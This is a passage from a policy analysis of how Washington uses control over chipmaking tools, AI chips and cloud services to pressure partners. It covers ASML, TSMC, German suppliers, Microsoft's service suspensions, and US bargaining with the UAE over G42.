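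Chinese demand remained strong, and the controls did not cover every machine. China bought 70 per cent of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2024. Space Daily reports that China accounted for 42 per cent of the company's business in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27 per cent a quarter earlier. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports that the share was down to 23 per cent, or about €2.7 billion, a year later. The later figure appears to include servicing, while ASML's regional shares usually cover only new machines, so the actual fall may be smaller or larger.

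American critics still think ASML sells too much to China. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) objects that the company also services Chinese customers' machines, including some that factories have upgraded to make 7-nanometre chips. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China in the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

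ASML would probably lose less by giving up Chinese orders now than it would have in 2023. It expects demand to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028, and Huxiu reports that long-term customer prepayments rose from €3.4 billion to €9.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. As with Nvidia's chips, another buyer may take a machine that China does not get, if that buyer wants the same model.

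### Why Washington held back

Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start. A former US official described the rule as a "pistol on the table" to Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. Dylan spent a few weeks in 2026 researching the negotiations and interviewing senior former officials from the US and Dutch governments to find out whether control of ASML had given the Dutch leverage over the United States. Dylan coded the interviews, for example by recording which reasons each person gave for not using the rule sooner.

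The main reason was regard for alliances. President Biden had promised to repair them, and his officials believed voluntary cooperation was worth having even if they could not measure its benefits. Some also feared foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former US officials said they had feared that the Dutch would retaliate by withholding ASML's machines. Several regretted not moving faster.

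Some evidence suggests that the Dutch did have leverage. Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, in October 2022, and a senior Commerce official called this a "down payment" towards getting allies to act. The Dutch then took months to publish their controls and let ASML keep shipping after publishing them. Dylan answers that Washington would not have imposed the October controls unless it expected them to hurt China's chip production, and that the two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance.

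The study has clear limits. It previews a forthcoming paper and does not say how many people Dylan interviewed. Former officials speak with hindsight, and they may cite loyalty to allies because it is a more flattering reason for restraint than fear. Washington also pressed allies harder than some of these officials suggest. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress". The administration later warned allies that it might use its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, kept supplying China with advanced technology.

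The rule put pressure on the Dutch partly because it made refusal less valuable. In the first section's model, a partner that refuses a demand keeps its policy, which is worth V. But if the Netherlands had refused to control the machines, Washington could have required US licences for them anyway. The Dutch would have kept the right to set their own rules but probably lost the Chinese sales. If that reduces V from 30 to 5, and D stays at 100, the partner complies whenever the gap between p and q exceeds 0.05. Even a government that doubts Washington will act may give way, because it has little to gain by refusing.

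When Washington claimed control over the older machines in October 2023, its pressure was also useful to the Dutch, who could tell Beijing that they were being coerced.

The restraint Dylan describes belonged to one administration. In mid-2026 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied it and, according to The Economist, repeatedly asked for evidence but received none. The Dutch trade minister went to Washington in late June to argue that his government enforced its controls strictly. Tech Policy Press notes that the Dutch government lobbied against the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to restrict equipment sales, instead of applying pressure of its own. This fits Dylan's finding that nobody in Washington expected the Dutch to use ASML as leverage. But the Dutch may also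 have lobbied because they thought it would work better than a threat.

### TSMC and the chips that reached Huawei

TSMC gave up a large customer fairly quickly when US law required it. In May 2020 Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue the year before. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments that September. Its revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020, because other customers wanted the capacity.

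Even so, TSMC's chips still reached Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made processor in one of Huawei's AI products. The processor matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Reuters reported the following April that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and cited a RAND researcher's estimate that TSMC had made nearly three million matching chips.

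None of this shows that TSMC knew where the chips were going. But a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, sees the design, so it can judge what a chip is for even if the customer lies. The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 relies on this, requiring foundries to presume that any processor made with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology is a controlled AI chip, with a few exceptions. One covers designers that the US government has approved or that come from certain trusted places. Another covers chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, if a trusted company packages them and confirms the count. Most phone processors pass this test, but Nvidia's B200, which has 208 billion transistors, does not.

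The November 2026 rule narrowed these exceptions for designers in countries such as Singapore, so TSMC has to be more suspicious of some customers in partner states. An order from a small Singaporean designer might earn TSMC a few million dollars, but a mistake could cost it hundreds of times as much, so it may decline the order. The designer would then lose its supply even though nobody in Washington had decided to cut it off, and Singapore's government could do little to prevent this by complying with American demands.

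Washington also has leverage over TSMC's factory in Nanjing, China, which makes older chips using American tools and parts. The Biden administration gave waivers to TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix for their Chinese factories. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the waivers put coalition unity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness. The Trump administration ended TSMC's open-ended permission on 31 December 2025 and replaced it with an annual licence.

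The Nanjing factory has only about 3 per cent of TSMC's capacity, so losing it would not be a disaster. But yearly renewal gives Washington a regular chance to make demands without having to revoke a permission already in force. It also makes TSMC less sure of the factory's supplies, because each licence lasts only a year and the factory is meant to run for decades.

### Customers with business in China

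TSMC could afford to obey partly because North American companies provided about 70 per cent of its revenue in 2024 and Chinese companies only about a tenth. German suppliers to the chip industry have behaved differently, even though many also sell fairly little to China.

Germann and colleagues examined three of these suppliers using annual reports and commercial data on their factories, suppliers and customers.

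| Company | Product | Assets in the United States | China's share of revenue | Response to US controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Gases and chemicals for chipmaking | 64% of long-term assets | 13% | Invested in a new Chinese site and planned to buy more raw materials there |
| Siemens | Chip design software, among much else | 43% of long-term assets | 12% | Kept two Chinese distributors until Washington blacklisted them |
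| SÜSS MicroTec | Lithography and mask-cleaning equipment | 15% of invested capital | About a third | Expanded in Taiwan and looked for substitutes for American suppliers |

All three depend on American assets or technology, and all three looked for legal ways to keep selling to China. In 2022 China took about 26 per cent of Germany's exports of chipmaking equipment and 51 per cent of South Korea's, yet South Korean companies have more often pulled back from China before Washington forced them to. Direct sales to China therefore do not explain well how companies behave.

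Germann and colleagues propose "secondary exposure" as the explanation. All three companies supply Infineon, a German maker of car chips that earns 32 per cent of its revenue in China. Infineon in turn supplies the German car industry, which has factories and customers in China that Beijing could target. A chip supplier that joined the American embargo too eagerly might therefore expose its best customers at home to retaliation. German companies have even been advised to show that US regulators are forcing them to act, the same excuse that the zero threshold gave the Dutch.

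The supply links are well documented, but their effect on the companies' decisions is an inference. The study doesn't include any managers saying that worry about carmakers shaped their choices. Merck might build in China simply to be near its customers, and SÜSS MicroTec's own Chinese sales are large enough to explain its conduct. Germann and colleagues also contrast the German companies with ASML, which they describe as following US sanctions "in law and in spirit". That description is too favorable to ASML, given the shipments of late 2023.

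### Why foreign suppliers defect

Washington had similar trouble with foreign suppliers during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan jointly embargoed sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno use CoCom's history to argue that such coalitions weaken over time.

One reason is that the list of forbidden goods tends to grow. Almost any advanced technology has some military use, each crisis brings calls for new restrictions, and politicians gain little by defending exports to a rival. As the list grows, suppliers lose more sales and the controls become harder to enforce. Members of CoCom, including the United States, also asked for exceptions, which ran into the thousands a year during the 1970s. The other members followed the US example.

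Defection also spreads from one company to the next, because a supplier that expects its competitors to cheat expects to lose market share by complying. Toshiba Machine of Japan at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar ones in breach of the rules. Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg then supplied equipment that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers.

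When allies would not cooperate, Washington tried to control their companies directly. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on European companies working on a Soviet gas pipeline. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, a close friend of President Reagan, said her country had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The companies had their factories in Europe, and European governments had more influence over them than Washington did. Those governments told the companies to ignore the American rules and fulfil their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

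Lind and Mastanduno think conditions are worse today. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about a tenth of the CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Most of these countries also feel less threatened by China than western Europe did by the Soviet Union. Washington now negotiates with each government separately, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile between one country's announcement and the next.

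Broad controls also encourage companies to do without American parts. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where the US share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 as foreign makers avoided components under US control. Other changes in the industry may also have contributed to that fall. Chip equipment makers have the same incentive to avoid American parts, as SÜSS MicroTec's search for new suppliers shows.

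Dylan disagrees, arguing that ASML's American content would make defection very damaging to the Dutch. ASML relies on Cymer's light source, a large research site in Connecticut, inspection tools from San Jose, and chips that American companies designed with American software. If the Dutch government defied Washington by withholding EUV machines, it would greatly harm the United States but could ruin ASML. Washington could also retaliate in finance or defence, where the Netherlands is much weaker.

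The two views fit different products. ASML cannot replace the EUV light source in the next few years, whereas a maker of simpler equipment may find a substitute for an American part within a year. Lowering the threshold from 25 per cent to zero widens this difference, because a company must then replace all of its controlled American parts, rather than just some of them, to escape US control. That is hopeless for an EUV machine but may be feasible for a simple tool.

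American control over ASML is therefore likely to last, but Washington would find it hard to use against other partners. Taiwan and South Korea each accounted for about 30 per cent of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026, or more than €3.6 billion, well ahead of China. An order to stop supplying either would cost ASML more than the controls on sales to China ever have, and the Dutch government would be defending trade with a friendly state. Such an order would also stop the expansion of the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make the processors and memory for Nvidia's chips.

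## Cloud companies and the power to switch off a service

A cloud company can close an account within hours, leaving the customer without the computing it rented. By contrast, AI chips keep working after delivery, even if the seller never gets another export licence. Similarly, if ASML stopped selling to a chip factory, the machines already there would keep running, at least until they needed parts.

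The table compares two hypothetical partner-country ministries with a power reactor that has just refuelled and will need new fuel in about 18 months. One ministry owns 10,000 AI chips and plans to buy 4,000 more each year, while the other rents 10,000 from an American cloud company.

| Customer | On the day supply stops | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry that owns its chips | 10,000 chips work | 10,000 chips work, instead of 14,000 |
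| Ministry that rents | No chips | No chips, unless it has found another provider |
| Power reactor | Full power | Full power, with about six months of fuel left |

A suspension can also lock customers out of their stored data. When Microsoft cut off the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025, Nayara complained that it could not properly access its own data and software tools, S&P Global reports.

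In the first section's model, a fast cutoff raises D, the partner's loss, because the partner has no time to find a substitute. Speed can also help assurance, because a cloud company can restore a service as quickly as it stopped it. But coercion requires a warning, and a customer can use the time before the deadline to copy its data and look for another provider.

### Who can order a suspension

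Washington's most direct tool for cutting off a cloud service is sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency forbid Americans from dealing with a named person, company or government. The Treasury administers these sanctions and can license exceptions. The government can also stop a service under other authorities, and the company can stop it on its own.

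| Who acts | Legal basis | What they can stop | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US President and Treasury | Sanctions law | Nearly all dealings with a named customer | Ask for a licence, or sue |
| US Commerce Department | Export control law | Supply of chips and controlled software | Apply for a licence |
| Another government, or the EU | Its own sanctions law | Services from companies under its jurisdiction | Ask for an exemption, or serve the customer from elsewhere |
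| A court | The law at issue in the case | Whatever the order names | Appeal |
| The cloud company | Its contract with the customer | Uses that break its terms | Defend its decision if the customer sues |

Export law is weaker here than sanctions law because it does not yet cover the rental of computing itself.

*How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* puts the maximum criminal penalty for ignoring sanctions at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. One email account might earn Microsoft a few hundred dollars a year, so a cautious company has good reason to cut off more than the law requires, a practice lawyers call overcompliance.

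Companies can challenge sanctions in court. Judges usually defer to presidents on national security, but in 2020 federal courts blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the 1977 Act exempts informational materials. That exemption might protect a customer's email and documents, but it would be harder to apply to rented AI computing.

### What Microsoft promised Europe

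In April 2025, during a trade dispute between Washington and the European Union, Microsoft (2025) announced five commitments to Europe. It said it would raise its European data-centre capacity by 40 per cent in two years. It also promised to "promptly and vigorously" contest any government order to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, going to court if necessary. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

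Microsoft also planned to store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend services. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company would turn to such arrangements if it was losing in court, according to Chan (2025), in *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*. A year later, two Microsoft executives, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), reported in *One year on* that the promise was now legally binding in those contracts. They also reported that Microsoft had made a continuity agreement with Delos Cloud, a German subsidiary of the software company SAP, and that an all-European board now oversaw its European activities.

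A government with this clause in its contract could sue Microsoft for obeying an order to cut off service without contesting it. It probably could not make Microsoft keep the service running after American courts had upheld the order, because a contract does not excuse a company from obeying the law of its home country. Microsoft has promised only to try to prevent a shutdown. A European court might award damages if Microsoft broke that promise, but damages would not restore a ministry's access to its email.

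The clause is also narrow. It concerns orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, and Microsoft could argue that it does not cover sanctions against one official or agency. Microsoft announced the clause for national governments and the European Commission, so a hospital, a city or a private company may not have it in their contracts.

Microsoft serves Europe through companies with European headquarters, which may give customers there a little protection from US sanctions. Most US sanctions bind American companies and their foreign branches, but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The protection is weak if the American parent supplies the software and engineers, because the parent may then be serving the sanctioned customer indirectly.

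A lawsuit protects the customer only if a judge freezes the order while the case continues. Otherwise Microsoft has to suspend the service while it contests the order. In an earlier case, Microsoft delayed the government by more than four years, but Congress then gave the government most of what it wanted. Starting in 2013, Microsoft resisted an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed with it in 2016. In 2018 Congress changed the law so that such warrants cover data American companies hold abroad, though Microsoft emphasises that the new law also lets it object to demands that conflict with EU law.

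The copies in Switzerland could be more useful than the lawsuit, because Microsoft can store them there before any order forbids it. But Microsoft's partners would have to run a very complicated system without the company's engineers, and the system would become less secure as new flaws appeared. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm of independent analysts, left open whether the commitments were "more theatre or reality". Smith called an order to suspend European operations "exceedingly unlikely", according to the Atlantic Council.

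### Three suspensions in 2025

Microsoft was at the centre of three disputes over suspended services in 2025. Washington did not order it to cut off a partner's government in any of them.

| Customer | Reason for the suspension | Who decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | US sanctions | Disputed between Microsoft and court staff | The prosecutor moved to a Swiss email service |
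| Nayara Energy, India | EU sanctions | Microsoft | Microsoft restored service within days |
| A unit of Israel's defence ministry | Microsoft's terms of service | Microsoft | Microsoft disabled specified services and continued its review |

#### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. According to The Week's *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor halts tribunal's work* (2025), ICC staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The court declined to comment, and Microsoft did not respond.

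In June Smith denied that Microsoft had stopped or suspended its services to the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that the company said it had stayed in contact with the ICC while Khan's account was being disconnected. The denial is consistent with what the staff said, since Microsoft could have cut off one official and kept serving everyone else.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further in evidence to British MPs in February 2026, saying that ending Khan's service was the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's". He compared it to Parliament's IT service switching off an MP's email. An MP objected that Microsoft had to follow once the United States had sanctioned Khan. "We did," Milward replied, then repeated that the court controlled its own users. The exchange is in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India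 and EU* (2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct the evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

That request makes Milward's version hard to rely on, but it does not prove the staff right. On either account, Khan lost his email because of American sanctions. If the court did cut off his email, it did so because it feared how the sanctions might affect its supplier.

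#### Nayara Energy

Nayara owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. WorldECR (2025) reports that the EU imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13 per cent of its shares. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara ten days later. Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to restore them, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract, and the court issued notice to Microsoft the same day. Rediff (2025) reports that Microsoft restored email, Teams and other services on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing.

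Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European sanctions. EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to business done there, but not usually to what an Indian subsidiary does in India, so Nayara had a reasonable argument. Microsoft gave little public explanation. ThePrint reports that a spokesperson said the company was committed to supporting its customers in India and worldwide.

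The court did not rule on whether Microsoft could lawfully suspend Nayara's service. It recorded that the immediate problem was over and allowed Nayara to return to court if it recurred. Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the company withdrew its petition.

The refinery also cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The effect of losing Microsoft's services for two days is therefore unclear. The case shows that a local court can quickly put pressure on a cloud company that has staff, assets and other customers in the country.

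#### The Israeli military unit

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid such use. The company began a review, and in September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

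Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's files. It relied on its own business records, which supported "elements" of the reporting, including the unit's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, but did not confirm all of it. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel.

Smith presented the suspension as a commercial decision and wrote that Microsoft was "not a government or a country". Israel is a close US partner, and its dispute was with its supplier, not with Washington. Such a partner can meet every US demand and still lose a service, which raises q, the chance of a cutoff after compliance. The suspension also shows that a cloud company can stop some services to one unit and leave others running.

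### Sanctions on the whole court

By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court (ICC). On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself and gave the court and its supporters six months to respond, according to *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson 2026). The ICC is not a state, but its members include most of the United States' European partners. The ultimatum is coercive because the court can still change its conduct before the deadline.

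Researchers had expected full sanctions to bring the International Criminal Court to a halt, since it uses American software for everything from evidence to payroll. But the Russian state news agency Sputnik, citing a Dutch newspaper, reported in *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026) that the US Treasury issued a licence the same day, with no end date, allowing American companies to keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. Asked about it, the State Department said sanctions often include exemptions that serve US economic and security interests.

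If that report is right, Washington did not use its most damaging tool even against an institution it wanted to weaken. Part of the reason may be that some governments had warned US officials that full sanctions would hurt American companies too. The Treasury can also usually revoke a licence at any time, so it may be keeping that threat in reserve.

CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reported in September that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had already dropped its ICC contracts. Three days later, Ведомости's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the court, which is hard to reconcile with a licence that let American companies continue doing so. ProcoliX's departure matters for European plans because it suggests that a European supplier may also drop a customer when it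 fears American sanctions.

### How much has moved

European governments have begun to consider the risk of a cutoff when they buy cloud services. Purchasing rules and contract awards now reflect a goal that had been mostly political for years, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026). Buyers usually call such a service a sovereign cloud, meaning that local companies or staff control it and it can keep running without a foreign supplier's consent.

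In April 2026 the European Commission awarded sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. Post Telecom of Luxembourg, Proximus of Belgium, StackIT of Germany and Scaleway of France led the winning groups, according to 凤凰网's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026). The Dutch government signed a framework agreement with StackIT the same month. Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal agencies and German public broadcasters have since added sovereignty requirements to their tenders.

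The Commission's contracts are small, averaging at most €30 million a year, while Microsoft says it invests tens of billions of dollars a year in European data centres. Microsoft's figure is about a thousand times larger, though it measures a supplier's investment rather than a customer's spending. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated in 2025 that European providers had about 15 per cent of the European cloud market, against about 70 per cent for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The three American companies still dominated the market in November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026).

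Most completed migrations involve email and office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email system in October 2025. That month the ICC, which has about 900 staff, confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. In September 2026 the court decided to give up every system owned by companies under US jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026).

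The court's other systems will be harder to replace. Its prosecutors manage evidence on a platform from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. They also use a Boston company's storage service. Herman von Hebel, the court's former registrar, said the court had been building these systems for years and was not concerned about the suppliers' nationality when it began.

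Sovereign clouds also vary in how much American technology they use. S3NS, one of the companies in the Commission's project, is a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales. It is certified in France to handle sensitive government data, but it still relies on Google's software. The European companies generally need American-designed chips for AI work too. Even so, moving to a European provider slows a cutoff, because the provider's existing chips would keep working even if Washington refused to license its next order.

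### Do the promises weaken the threat?

Microsoft's promise would make an American threat less believable if courts were likely to block the order. If its lawsuits stopped half of all suspensions, then in the first section's model p, the chance of a cutoff after refusal, would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and q, the chance after compliance, would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. With D at 100, the expected benefit of complying would be (0.3 − 0.05) × 100 = 25. The partner values its policy at 30, which is more than this benefit, so it would refuse.

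A promise that customers believe but courts do not support helps Washington. Suppose the lawsuits would always fail, but the partner believes the promise and stays with Microsoft. In a crisis, p and q are still 0.6 and 0.1 and D is still 100, so the benefit of complying is 50 and the partner gives in. If it had doubted the promise and moved enough of its work to cut D to 50, the benefit would have been only 25 and it could have refused.

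The more likely outcome depends on the order. Courts rarely stop sanctions on a named official, agency or company, so the promise would probably do little to protect such a customer. An order to shut down cloud services across a whole European country would be much easier to fight. Microsoft could lose a large part of its foreign business, and other American companies and many members of Congress would probably oppose the order too. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, told Milward that the US government had "a much bigger stick" over Microsoft than anyone else. Milward replied that a company that willingly cut off customers would not stay in business for long.

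So far, the companies' reassurances seem to have preserved more dependence than they have removed. Microsoft planned to expand in Europe while promising to defend its customers there, and most of them have stayed. American policy also encourages customers outside Europe to rent computing from American companies. The November 2026 chip rule exempts users with US headquarters, which favours American cloud companies over local ones. Microsoft's investment in the Emirati company G42 also gave Microsoft a larger role in the UAE's AI industry.

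Each suspension works against this leverage, because other customers learn from it. An executive at T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, says European buyers now cite Khan's email and American limits on exporting some AI models among their reasons for concern. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, says the United States has shown that it can use an AI "kill switch", and links this to a wave of European and British measures to build local alternatives.

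Customers can reduce the threat without leaving an American provider. If its service were suspended, a ministry that keeps current copies of its data elsewhere, holds its own encryption keys and has practised moving its main systems might lose two weeks of work instead of a year. Google Cloud says public buyers increasingly ask about keys and exit arrangements. If many partners prepare in this way, D could fall well before American companies' market share does.

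## Bargaining with partners over chips: the Gulf states and others

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best test so far of whether Washington can use AI chips to change a partner's conduct. Emirati companies have needed US licences for the most advanced chips since 2023, and the UAE has made several concessions to get them. Most of the bargaining concerns G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. A demand on G42 is nearly a demand on the state, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

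| When | What Washington wanted | What it threatened or offered | What the UAE gave | What companies gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | A break between G42 and its Chinese suppliers | Possible blacklisting, or access to American technology | G42 removed Huawei equipment and accepted security rules | Microsoft got a stake, a board seat and a large cloud customer |
| May 2025 | Investment in the United States | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year | A promise of matching American investments | Nvidia got a huge prospective order; OpenAI and Oracle got a new site |
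| Autumn 2025 | Firm investment plans and strict security | Licences, first for American companies and then for G42 | Investment plans, security and reporting | Microsoft and Oracle got licences before G42 did |
| Early 2026 | Proof that no barred user was on G42's machines | Continued access | A monitoring system that meets American specifications | Deliveries of Nvidia chips to the UAE began |
| July 2026 | American ownership of G42, or a fresh application, by April 2027 | Licence-free chips until then | Help in the Iran war and stronger export controls | Eight American companies got licence-free access with no end date |

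### G42 gives up Huawei

American officials feared that G42 would let Chinese companies use chips they could not buy. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence for American goods and often cannot get one. His *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) accused G42 of extensive business with Chinese military companies, state-owned entities and intelligence services. The letter, a copy of which is at The Cipher Brief, also warned that controls on Huawei would weaken if Huawei could reach advanced hardware and cloud computing through partners like G42.

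The letter cannot have started G42's break with China, because the company had said the month before that it would phase out Chinese hardware. American officials had been raising the subject in private. G42 already needed licences for Nvidia's best chips, and blacklisting would have restricted it further.

In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 had by then removed its Huawei equipment, and that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Nover's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* reports that the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal.

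The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. They drafted it in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft says the agreement requires them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. The company also says it consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress and changed the text in response.

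G42 gave way quickly partly because the demand was small. In 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets after Washington pressed it to remove Huawei from its mobile phone networks, among other conditions. Clearing one company's data centres was much cheaper than rebuilding a national phone network and made for a less public break with China. In the model from the first section, the UAE put a lower value, V, on what it had to give up.

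### A campus first, licences later

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42 would build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Gulf Today (2025) reports that the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026 with Nvidia's GB300 servers. Each server holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts, so that phase would need roughly 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips.

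Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported that Washington was considering letting the UAE buy a total of more than a million advanced chips. They quoted a critic who had raised concerns about G42 the year before and wanted safeguards before any more agreements. The UAE promised money in return. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) describes "dual investments", with Emirati money going into data centres in both the United States and Abu Dhabi.

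The announcement did not bring G42 any chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that in the autumn Washington approved exports for American companies' projects in the UAE, such as Oracle's, after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investment. G42's own applications were still pending, and the company responded by advertising its "gold-standard" security. The delay gave Washington a second chance to bargain over chips it had already offered in May, and showed the UAE that a president's announcement does not guarantee supply.

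Microsoft did better. Under President Biden it won licences to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more, bringing the total to 81,900, almost four times the earlier figure. Smith said the company had to meet "very strict conditions", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

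In September 2025 G42 was also considering chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm for part of the campus, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025). All three companies are American, so buying from them would reduce G42's dependence on Nvidia but not on the US government.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department finally let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. This was a bigger approval than Microsoft's, because a GB300 is far more powerful than an A100. But 35,000 chips would draw only about 68 megawatts, a third of the first phase's power. A full gigawatt needs roughly 500,000 chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026).

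Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Soliman urged the department to publish those requirements and set a timetable for deliveries, so that companies could plan. Publishing the requirements would also help other partners. G42 presumably knows the terms of its own licence, but the Indonesian or Brazilian government cannot tell what it would have to do to get the same treatment.

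### Permission with an end date

By February 2026 G42 was building a system to let American officials see who was using its computers. According to TNW, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress that the system would let policymakers confirm that nobody was breaking US export rules by using G42's machines in the UAE. He called it "unprecedented" and said other members of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains, might adopt it.

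Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after a meeting in March, the State Department promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance". In May the UAE ambassador, Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch of chips had arrived, but did not say how many (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). He told his American audience that the UAE was "not hedging" and "not diversifying away".

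Washington went much further in July 2026, when a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the UAE from a country group for missile concerns to one for close partners. The rule let the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies in the UAE (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) buy advanced AI chips without a licence. Other Emirati buyers, including state-owned corporations, still need a licence or individual approval, but the Commerce Secretary must decide requests for approval within 30 days.

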